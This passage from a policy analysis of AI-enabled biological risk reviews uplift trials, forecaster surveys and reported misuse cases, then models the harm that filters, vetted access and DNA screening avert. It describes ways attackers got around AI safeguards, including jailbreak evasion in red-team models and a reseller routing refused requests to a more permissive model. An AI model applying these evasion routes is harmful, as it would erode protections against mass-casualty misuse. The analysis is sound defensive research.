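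The trial is much weaker evidence against modest uplift. Its designers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that a true doubling of the odds would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result. Putting the upper limit of 2.62 into the running example would raise novices' laboratory success from 1% to 2.6%. The harm AI adds would then be about 21 invented units, down from 100 in the novice-uplift model but still four times the figure in the physical-bottleneck model.

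Conditions in the trial also differed from those an attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants attempt the tasks separately rather than as one project, which probably made success easier. But participants couldn't study at home or continue after eight weeks, and a determined attacker could do both.

### Why the novices failed

In the physical-bottleneck model, novices fail because they lack skills that no text can teach. The results for individual tasks fit that explanation poorly. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging cells' health by eye, yet more than half the participants managed it without AI. DNA assembly depends much more on choosing the right fragments and reagents, which someone can do at a desk, and fewer than one in five managed it.

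AI was particularly unhelpful with DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research organization. They found that the AI often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. Models from 2026 recommended the right ones. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

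Bad advice becomes less of a barrier as AI improves, so the trial is weak evidence for a lasting physical bottleneck. But even good advice might not be enough. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, and two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Repeating the trial with newer models could show how much difference better advice makes, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat as of early December 2026.

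Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for security. Their argument rests on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. The cell culture result supports them, but 93% of the participants without AI failed to finish three supposedly foundational tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Inexperience seems to stop most people for a couple of months, but nobody has tested whether it would stop the most persistent for a year.

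### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with or without AI, on behalf of SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the coding and design problems, mostly one each, in one condition only. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

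After adjustment, novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), overstates this gain because 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. Experts outscored novices with AI in molecular biology, 33% to 25%. The comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

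Novices with AI did no better than those without it on one long virology design problem, scoring 53% compared with 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and suspect that this removed most of the work AI could have saved. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from AI helping novices find the right information. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the AI sometimes refused to help.

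About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but it doesn't mean 90% of would-be attackers would get the help they wanted, because answering test questions is different from planning an attack over several months.

Several differences probably explain why the same generation of AI helped so much here and so little in the laboratory. A participant at a computer could copy an answer from the screen, which is impossible with a living cell culture, and the best AI model working alone usually outscored the people using AI. Experts had also written the test questions in the kind of technical language that gets good answers out of an AI, while novices in the laboratory had to notice for themselves that something was going wrong and then describe it. Finally, the main laboratory measure required success at three tasks, so failing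 one cancelled any gain on the others.

Both the novice-uplift and physical-bottleneck models predict that novices will give better answers in desk-based tasks, so the study doesn't favor either one. It counts against a strict expert-acceleration model, in which novices gain nothing, but is consistent with a looser version in which novices give better answers but still can't do anything dangerous with them.

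### Experts

The first trials with experts used AI that is now long out of date. In 2024, RAND tested 36 people, from novices to experts, on planning a biological attack and found no significant benefit from either of two chatbots. The participants used public versions, which sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

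Later trials found larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to work out on paper how to reconstruct a virus, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet. In 2026, the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial in which 33 participants wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those without it scored 0.37, a significant difference. None of the plans was fully viable.

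Whether experts or novices gained more depends on the measure. Mythos Preview multiplied the experts' scores by about 1.7, while the novices in the computer study became about 3.5 times as accurate. In percentage points, the experts gained 27 and the novices 12. The tasks, scoring and AI also differed, which makes the gains hard to compare. Estimating risk along a chain of steps also requires the probability that a step succeeds. A score doesn't give this probability, because a plan that earns 64% of the marks will still fail if it contains one fatal mistake.

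The expert trials fit the expert-acceleration model better than a model in which only novices benefit. They don't test the physical-bottleneck model, because the participants didn't have to make anything. A trial of experts at the laboratory bench would test it, but nobody had published one by May 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. There were also no published trials of people with some laboratory experience, so the evidence doesn't cover the disgruntled or half-trained scientists who worry many specialists.

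Demonstrations show that AI can help trained scientists with real laboratory work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its AI had improved a procedure for copying DNA. But these demonstrations don't compare similar scientists working with and without AI. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the world's scarcest weapons expertise relied heavily on the opinions of a small number of specialists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the evaluations of its 2025 models as clear evidence that they couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but calls the evidence on current models uncertain.

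### How forecasters reacted to the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute of 77 people about the Active Site trial. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They made their forecasts before they knew the trial's results, and 65 of them answered again three months later, when they knew them.

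| Share finishing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was at first. Such errors are a reason for caution about risk models that take their numbers from expert judgment, as Righetti's and SaferAI's largely do.

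The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell only to 0.2% when respondents learned that AI had helped novices far less than they expected. Of the 65 who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

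Someone who thought most of the risk came from novices using AI should have reacted more strongly. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with various results. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Those figures lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% if nobody succeeded. It is as if respondents thought that two thirds of the present risk had nothing to do with novices' laboratory skills, and that the other third would grow in proportion to those skills.

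That is rough arithmetic on medians, and the answers aren't fully consistent. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. But when asked about a success rate of 25%, respondents gave a median risk more than twice as high. The question may have made them think harder about the link between success and outbreak risk. They might also have taken success among novices as a sign that AI was helping experts too.

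The survey therefore can't show which model is true. Its informed respondents disagreed widely about the risk (the middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%) and saw the trial as relevant but far from decisive. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. Those predictions may be too low if wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, because SecureBio and RAND found that the advice had improved considerably.

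### Misuse that Anthropic has caught

Unlike trials, which measure what people can do with AI, a company's records show who is using it and what they are trying to do. Anthropic's threat report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All five of its biological cases involve working scientists. Several had links to state-supported research, but Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

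The scientists mostly wanted help with research tasks done outside the lab. In one case, someone spent about an hour using Claude to draft a complete grant application for work on a family of viruses. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The company's filters had confined this researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, a platform resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

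These cases fit the expert-acceleration model because the users already had training and institutional support, and AI saved them time. But the way Anthropic chose the cases favors this finding. It describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical ones. It reasons that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people and that its safeguards would probably stop such requests, and it says it set out to report subtler ones. The cases therefore don't show that novices aren't trying, since novices blocked by a filter on their first question wouldn't be notable enough to include.

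Anthropic can't see people who use other developers' AI or run downloadable models on their own computers. Its broader search covered only 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few could also have had dangerous uses. A count of people with no scientific background who asked for dangerous help would be more useful for testing the novice-uplift model, but the report doesn't include one.

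The weapons cases in the same report show that even skilled people faced physical limits. A group in northern Yemen, which already had hardware and expertise, used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance for rockets. Its members test-fired one, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. AI sped up the software work and could help interpret the failure, but the group still had to build and launch the rocket.

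In cyberattacks, less skilled people gained too. According to Anthropic, a politically motivated hacker, loosely connected criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These cases seem to show both novice uplift and expert acceleration. They are weak evidence about biology, however, because an AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack itself. Someone who believes in a physical bottleneck would expect roughly this contrast, with large gains for unskilled people where there is no laboratory work and small gains where there is.

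### Whether expert uplift comes first

Some people who study biological risk think novice trials measure the wrong thing. They argue that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous, so expert uplift is an early sign of later novice uplift. If they are right, a trial in which AI helps novices little is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

The argument follows from the risk chain. Suppose an attack has five hard steps. An expert can do four of them without help, a novice can do none, and AI has the same chance of getting either of them through any one step.

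| Chance that AI gets someone through a step (made-up case) | Expert succeeds | Novice succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |

At 50%, AI has already made the expert dangerous, but very few novices in a trial would succeed. As AI improves from 50% to 90%, the expert's chance of success less than doubles, while the novice's rises nineteenfold. Few novices might therefore succeed in trials for a long time, and then the danger could grow quickly.

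The order isn't guaranteed, though. Uplift depends on what people could have done without AI, and an expert might have gotten past the missing step by asking a colleague. AI might then add more for a novice who has nobody to ask. The made-up case also assumes that AI can help equally with every step. If one step takes hands-on skill, the expert already has it, but the novice may never get it from a chatbot. Expert uplift would then rise without novice uplift following, so it wouldn't be an early sign of novice uplift.

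Anthropic's models reached the company's threshold for known weapons (CB-1) before its threshold for novel weapons (CB-2). This does not contradict the argument, despite the apparently reversed order, because the argument is about who first becomes able to complete the same task, and the two thresholds concern different tasks.

The best real example comes from cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign run largely by AI. Less than a year later, it had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. This looks like a skilled group going first and others following, but anyone can download, copy and reuse software, which isn't true of laboratory skill. Giving novices and trained biologists the same harmless laboratory tasks and the same AI would test the claim for biology.

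## Estimating what each safeguard does under each model

To compare safeguards, an analyst needs a table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each threat model. Each cell holds the harm averted, meaning the expected yearly harm that the safeguard would remove if that model were right. To fill a cell, she asks which step of the attack the safeguard makes harder, how many attackers it stops there, and how many of those could get the same help elsewhere. The answers multiply:

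**harm averted = yearly harm without safeguards × share of it that depends on the step × share of attackers the safeguard stops there × share of those who find no way around it**

These estimates need a more detailed running example, so this section replaces the earlier figures with new invented ones. The example now measures harm in deaths, includes DNA screening as a third safeguard and gives all three safeguards the same cost. It omits the physical-bottleneck model, in which AI adds too little harm for an AI safeguard to avert much.

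| Deaths a year (invented numbers) | Novice-uplift | Expert-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without safeguards | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Averted by A, a request filter | 900 | 100 |
| Averted by B, vetted access | 200 | 700 |
| Averted by C, DNA synthesis screening | 500 | 400 |

Subtracting a safeguard's figure from the top row gives the residual harm, meaning the harm that remains with the safeguard in place. With the filter, the residual harm is 1,100 deaths a year in the novice-uplift model and 900 in the expert-acceleration model.

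The filter's two figures could come from answers like these:

| Request filter (invented numbers) | Novice-uplift | Expert-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without safeguards | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that depends on AI answers | 75% | 50% |
| Share of attackers the filter stops | 75% | 40% |
| Share of those with no way around it | 80% | 50% |
| Harm averted | 900 | 100 |

Each share needs its own evidence. The first comes from the threat model, and testers can measure the second by trying to beat the filter. The last depends on what other companies sell or give away. If the free release of an equally capable AI model without a filter cut the last share from 80% to 20% for novices, the filter would avert 225 deaths instead of 900, even though testers would find it just as hard to beat.

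### What each safeguard blocks, and for whom

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | If novices are the danger | If experts are the danger | If a physical step is the obstacle | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Getting instructions and advice | Large effect | Small effect, unless it also blocks ordinary biology | Little effect | Another AI model |
| Vetted access | Using the most capable AI for biology | Small effect | Large effect, if dangerous experts fail the checks | Little effect | Someone else's account, or another AI model |
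| DNA synthesis screening | Getting genetic material | Medium effect | Medium effect, weaker for new sequences | Makes a physical step harder still | A supplier that doesn't screen |
| Protection of model weights | Running the AI without its safeguards | Keeps the filter useful | Keeps vetting useful | Little effect | A model anyone can download |
| Detection and medical response | Turning a release into mass death | Better against known agents | Worse against new agents | Same effect whatever the attacker's route | An agent nobody has prepared for |

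A filter's entry depends on how much it blocks. In September 2026, Anthropic explained that the safeguards on its 2025 models had mostly kept novices away from content that could help them recreate known weapons. Its newer safeguards, such as the filter on Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons. An analyst should give narrow and broad filters separate rows, because they differ in their downsides and in how much harm from experts they avert.

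In two of Anthropic's misuse cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, and a narrow filter let most of the work through, as Anthropic intended. Chatbot filters also don't cover the specialized software that experts may prefer. According to Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025.

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that no filter can reliably work out a user's intent in highly technical biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities is through programs for trusted users. This supports a high figure for vetting in the expert column, as long as the checks can recognize a dangerous expert. But Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A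 check on one of them would find a working scientist with no bad intentions. To detect the program, the company would have to vet the institute as well as the applicant.

The estimates for DNA screening differ less between the models because both novices and experts usually need genetic material. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a review of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. It argues that nearly every way of engineering a pandemic agent requires synthetic DNA, and that an order reveals both who the customer is and what they want. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay, so they have some stake in its conclusion.

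In the invented example, screening averts a larger share of the harm from experts (40%) than from novices (25%). That would make sense if experts building something new depended on custom DNA and some novices tried to get an existing agent instead. But screening could also avert a larger share of the harm from novices, because it works best on sequences that resemble known dangers. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues warn in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) that AI-designed sequences may be harder to judge by resemblance alone. The Institute for Progress considers this less urgent than the problem of suppliers that don't screen at all. It notes that developers have patched the screening software against redesigned sequences, and that a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way did not reliably keep working.

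Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the company's filter, vetting or monitoring, so protecting the weights prevents harm mainly by keeping those other safeguards in force. How much harm it prevents depends on how far the model is ahead of those that anyone can download. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its own downloadable model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. The model was roughly level with downloadable rivals on several tests, so withholding its weights would have done little to limit what an attacker could do in 2025.

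Stealing weights from a well-defended company probably takes a skilled team, but novices could use the stolen copy if it spread. Attackers also may not need to steal the weights. Anthropic found that other developers had trained models on Claude's answers, and it warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to those models. According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, the United States has no comprehensive federal regime that requires developers to meet security standards for weights.

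Detection and medical response reduce the deaths from a successful attack, whichever AI model or DNA supplier the attacker used. In Righetti's model, they would lower the number of deaths in an epidemic, while a filter would lower the share of people who succeed in the laboratory. However, the Institute for Progress expects vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment to take years to develop and deploy, noting that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage. Detection could also come before a release, in the form of the intelligence gathering that Montague would put first.

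### A safety case built on novices

A company that has tested its filter still has to estimate from the results how much harm the filter prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical AI developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers filters, refusal training, identity checks, account bans and payments to people who report jailbreaks.

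The attacker in their model is a novice, or "lone wolf", with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation uses three curves:

- The time-cost curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a certain amount of time. Specialists estimate one curve for a world without the AI model and another for the model without safeguards.
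- The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how much time novices would spend before they gave up.
- The safeguard evasion cost curve gives the time it takes to get a certain number of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards.

The developer measures the evasion curve with a red team, people it pays to beat the safeguards. The testers work through requests that specialists wrote to represent the path to harm, and graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the model without safeguards. The developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts, because frequent bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. It accounts for bans by adding the time a banned user would need to regain access, which a separate red team measures.

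Expected yearly harm is then

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers invest. Safeguards change only p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs r answers, getting them takes r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later. Many will have quit by then.

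Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm in a world without the AI model from the harm with the safeguarded model, and check whether the difference is below a threshold. The table of safeguards instead needs the harm with the unsafeguarded model minus the harm with the safeguarded one. The paper's printed formula for a world without the AI model uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded model, evidently by mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for a world without the model.

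In a made-up case, a filter delays both novices and experts by a day and a half for each answer. The same filter can still do a lot against novices and almost nothing against experts.

| Made-up case | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | 60 | 6 |
| Days to get them without safeguards, at two a day | 30 | 3 |
| Extra days spent on evasion | 90 | 9 |
| Share who would last long enough without safeguards | 40% | 98% |
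| Share who would last long enough with safeguards | 5% | 95% |
| Fall in the number who get all their answers | 88% | 3% |

To fill the expert column, the developer would have to replace most of the inputs. Experts make fewer attempts, start with a better chance of success and, if someone is paying them, may keep going for years. The red team would have to change too. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent than the average novice attacker and have at least the same resources, but the developer could infer little from those testers' results about how a funded team of biologists would do.

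Other parts of the model would need a new structure. In the model, AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. If AI let experts make a worse weapon, the damage D would also have to rise. Attackers in the model make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but an expert whose question the filter blocks might ask a colleague or use a textbook. The model represents identity checks as a delay because they make it harder to open a new account after a ban. Someone with a genuine university post might pass at once, so the expert version needs a probability of passing.

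The timing would also be wrong. The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. That was soon enough in a simulation with example numbers, where a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the threshold. In the made-up case, the expert has all six answers after 12 days, so a correction made within the month could come too late.

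Clymer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm or when there are many ways to cause it. A developer that followed their method would get a reasonable figure for the filter in the novice-uplift model but would need a different method to estimate the other column.

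### When attackers change route

The last share in the formula, for attackers who find no way around a safeguard, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what attackers know and choose. Risk analysts argued about this problem after the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method for estimating the chances of different chains of events and the damage each would do.

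The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and far more detail than the data could support in the department's assessment. It also questioned how analysts should model terrorists' behavior. The department replied that it would adopt all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations in later editions.

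*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) rejects the method for terrorism in general. Unlike a valve that fails in a power plant, terrorists can gather information and study several kinds of attack before deciding what to do, so the chance of each attack depends on the defenses.

Suppose a safeguard works on half of all days and the analyst doesn't know which. She estimates that an attack has a 50% chance of getting through. An attacker who knows the schedule attacks only on days when the safeguard is down, and always gets through. Better data on how often the safeguard works would not correct her estimate.

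Another risk analyst, Barry Ezell, replied that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had refuted none of their technical points. They also rejected the idea that intelligence analysts could solve the problem by accounting for terrorists' knowledge when estimating the chance of an attack. They thought this could be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

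Brown and Cox are right about attackers who compare routes, but not every attacker does. A novice who meets a refusal may try one other chatbot and give up, and a survey of the available chatbots could give a fair estimate of how often that second try would succeed. It is safer to assume that experts will find the best route left open. Suppose an expert would have a 60% chance of success with a company's best AI model and a 50% chance with the best downloadable one. Vetting that kept every such expert away from the company's model would then cut their chance of success by only a sixth.

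One operator in Anthropic's records behaved much as Brown and Cox would predict. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the platform that resold Claude to life scientists. The operator was back within days, and added a test to make sure that requests Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. But a filter still averts some harm if it pushes people to a worse model. The bird flu researcher, for example, had to make do with Anthropic's weakest models.

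In the invented example, vetted access averts 700 deaths under the expert-acceleration model. If half of the experts it stops could switch to an equally good AI system that doesn't vet its users, vetted access would avert 350 deaths, fewer than the 400 that screening averts.

An attacker blocked by DNA screening can try another supplier. Sentinel Bio's staff and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande modeled this, and the Institute for Progress describes their work. In their model, the attacker may give up before ordering or run into the police. Otherwise, he gets the DNA if he identifies a supplier that doesn't screen, picks one by chance, or picks one whose screening fails. A supplier that catches him may report him, but he can try again if nobody stops him. They found that screening by only a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, that the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to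 60%, and that 80% is a sensible target.

A simpler made-up version shows how retrying produces this pattern. Here, suppliers that screen orders catch 90% of the dangerous ones, the attacker picks suppliers at random, and he has a 50% chance of being arrested or giving up each time an order is caught.

| Suppliers that screen (made-up case) | Attacker gets the DNA with one try | Attacker gets the DNA with retries |
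|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

If the attacker can retry, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% lowers his chance of getting the DNA by about five percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 80% lowers it by about ten. If he could tell which suppliers don't screen, he would get the DNA every time until coverage reached 100%. For this reason the Institute for Progress opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, even though such lists would reward responsible companies.

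The essay also compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The comparison supports secrecy, but it fits poorly with the finding that low coverage achieves almost nothing. A professional car thief steals repeatedly and will eventually take a car with a tracker, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one successful order.

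Coverage is still a weak point. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary screening in the United States, with no binding enforcement. An analyst filling in the row for screening therefore has to decide whether to evaluate today's patchy coverage or a future legal requirement, which could avert several times as much harm.

### A forecast for two measures together

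Expert judgment can also fill the table. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked participants to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

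| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Together, the two measures remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, says they also bring the risk back close to the baseline if AI enables only 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

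This is encouraging, but it doesn't fill any single cell. The scenario is about non-experts, so it belongs in the novice-uplift column. The AI measure combines two safeguards, requiring the most advanced models to have both closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The DNA measure assumes that major economies legally require suppliers to check both customers and orders.

The combined figure is also compatible with very different rankings. Suppose each measure removes a fixed share of the risk that the other leaves. If they were equally effective, each alone would remove about 68% of the added risk. The total would be the same if one removed 80% and the other 47%, and either measure could be the more effective one. A company choosing between paying for AI safeguards and paying for DNA screening would need a forecast for each measure alone.

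The forecasts also reflect the forecasters' misjudgments about AI. Most respondents did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Since these respondents misjudged AI's abilities, they may also have overestimated or underestimated how well safeguards would contain them.

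### Why the effects don't add up

The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable favored layered defenses that combine safeguards on AI models with DNA screening and other controls. But an analyst who adds up the harm that each layer averts alone can get an impossible total. In the invented example, the three safeguards avert 100, 700 and 400 deaths in the expert-acceleration model when each is used alone. Those figures add up to 1,200, but only 1,000 people die each year in that model without safeguards.

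The sum is too high because it counts attackers twice when two safeguards would each have stopped them. If each safeguard removes the same share of whatever harm the others leave, the analyst should multiply the shares of harm they each leave. In the expert-acceleration model, the filter leaves 90% of the harm, vetting leaves 30% and screening leaves 60%. Together they leave 16.2%, or 162 deaths.

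| Deaths averted (invented numbers) | Novice-uplift, added | Novice-uplift, multiplied | Expert-acceleration, added | Expert-acceleration, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and vetting | 1,100 | 1,010 | 800 | 730 |
| Filter and screening | 1,400 | 1,175 | 500 | 460 |
| Vetting and screening | 700 | 650 | 1,100 | 820 |
| All three | 1,600 | 1,258 | 1,200 | 838 |

Multiplying is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and they may not. A biologist with a real university post could pass both an AI company's vetting and a DNA supplier's customer check because of that post. If everyone who got past vetting also got past screening, the two together would avert no more than the 700 deaths that vetting averts alone.

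Safeguards can also avert more harm together than the sum of what each averts alone. Suppose two companies offer equally good AI models and an attacker is willing to use either. A perfect filter at one company averts nothing, because the attacker will use the other company's model, but perfect filters at both would stop him. Similarly, protecting a model's weights does little if the public version answers every question anyway, but may be essential if the public version has a good filter.

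Every figure for harm averted depends on which other safeguards are already in place, so the analyst has to state that starting point. The invented figures assume there are no others. If the company in the expert-acceleration model introduced vetting first, 300 deaths a year would remain. Screening that prevented 40% of those deaths would then avert 120 a year, rather than the 400 shown in the table.

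## Weighting the models and averaging their results

A company that can strengthen only one safeguard needs a single figure for each option, but the table of harm averted gives each option a separate figure for every threat model. Bayesian model averaging combines these figures into one. The analyst weights each model by the probability she assigns to it given the evidence. She then multiplies the harm a safeguard averts in each model by that model's weight and adds the results.

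In the invented example, let p be the weight on the novice-uplift model, which leaves 1 − p for the expert-acceleration model. The request filter averts 900 deaths a year if novices are the danger and 100 if experts are, so its average is 900p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 800p. The same calculation gives 700 − 500p for vetted access and 400 + 100p for DNA screening.

| Weight on the novice-uplift model (invented numbers) | Filter | Vetting | Screening |
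|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 700 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 575 | 425 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.75 | 700 | 325 | 475 |
| 1 | 900 | 200 | 500 |

Leaving out the physical-bottleneck model makes little difference to the choice between the filter and vetting, since neither averts many deaths under it. If the company gave that model a weight of 40% and split the rest evenly between the other two models, the filter would still avert more deaths than vetting, about 300 compared with 270, though both figures are lower than before. Below, p is the novice-uplift model's share of the other two models' combined weight.

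### From a prior to an average

The weights come from Bayes' theorem, as Steel (2019) explains in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*:

**P(M | y) = P(y | M) × P(M) ÷ P(y)**

- M is one of the models, and y is the evidence.
- P(M) is the prior weight, the probability the analyst gave the model before she saw the evidence.
- P(y | M) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the model is right. If the model leaves a number open, such as novices' success rate, the analyst averages over the values it allows, counting each value in proportion to its probability under the model.
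- P(y) is the sum of P(y | M) × P(M) over all the models. Dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1.
- P(M | y) is the weight she uses in the average.

Suppose the analyst begins with equal weights and then finds evidence that is three times as probable under the expert-acceleration model as under the novice-uplift model. The novice-uplift model's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5), or 0.25. The filter's average drops from 500 deaths prevented to 300, and vetting's rises from 450 to 575, so she should now choose vetting.

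The quantity she averages has to mean the same thing in every model, as Steel points out. Deaths averted per year meets this requirement, but a safeguard's rank does not. The difference between first and second place is always one rank, but it represents 400 deaths averted per year in the novice-uplift model and 300 in the expert-acceleration model.

Averaging ranks would mislead the company in the example. With equal weights, all three safeguards have an average rank of 2, although the filter prevents 50 more deaths than either of the others. At p = 0.48, vetting has a better average rank than the filter, but the filter prevents 24 more deaths.

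### The weight at which the lead changes

The break-even weight is the value of p at which two safeguards have equal average benefit. For the filter and vetting, 100 + 800p equals 700 − 500p when p is 6/13, or about 0.46. Vetting leads below that weight and the filter leads above it. Screening never leads, because it beats the filter only when p is below 0.43 and beats vetting only when p is above 0.5. It comes closest at the break-even weight, where it averts 23 fewer deaths than either of the other two.

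There is a shortcut for any pair of safeguards that lead in different models:

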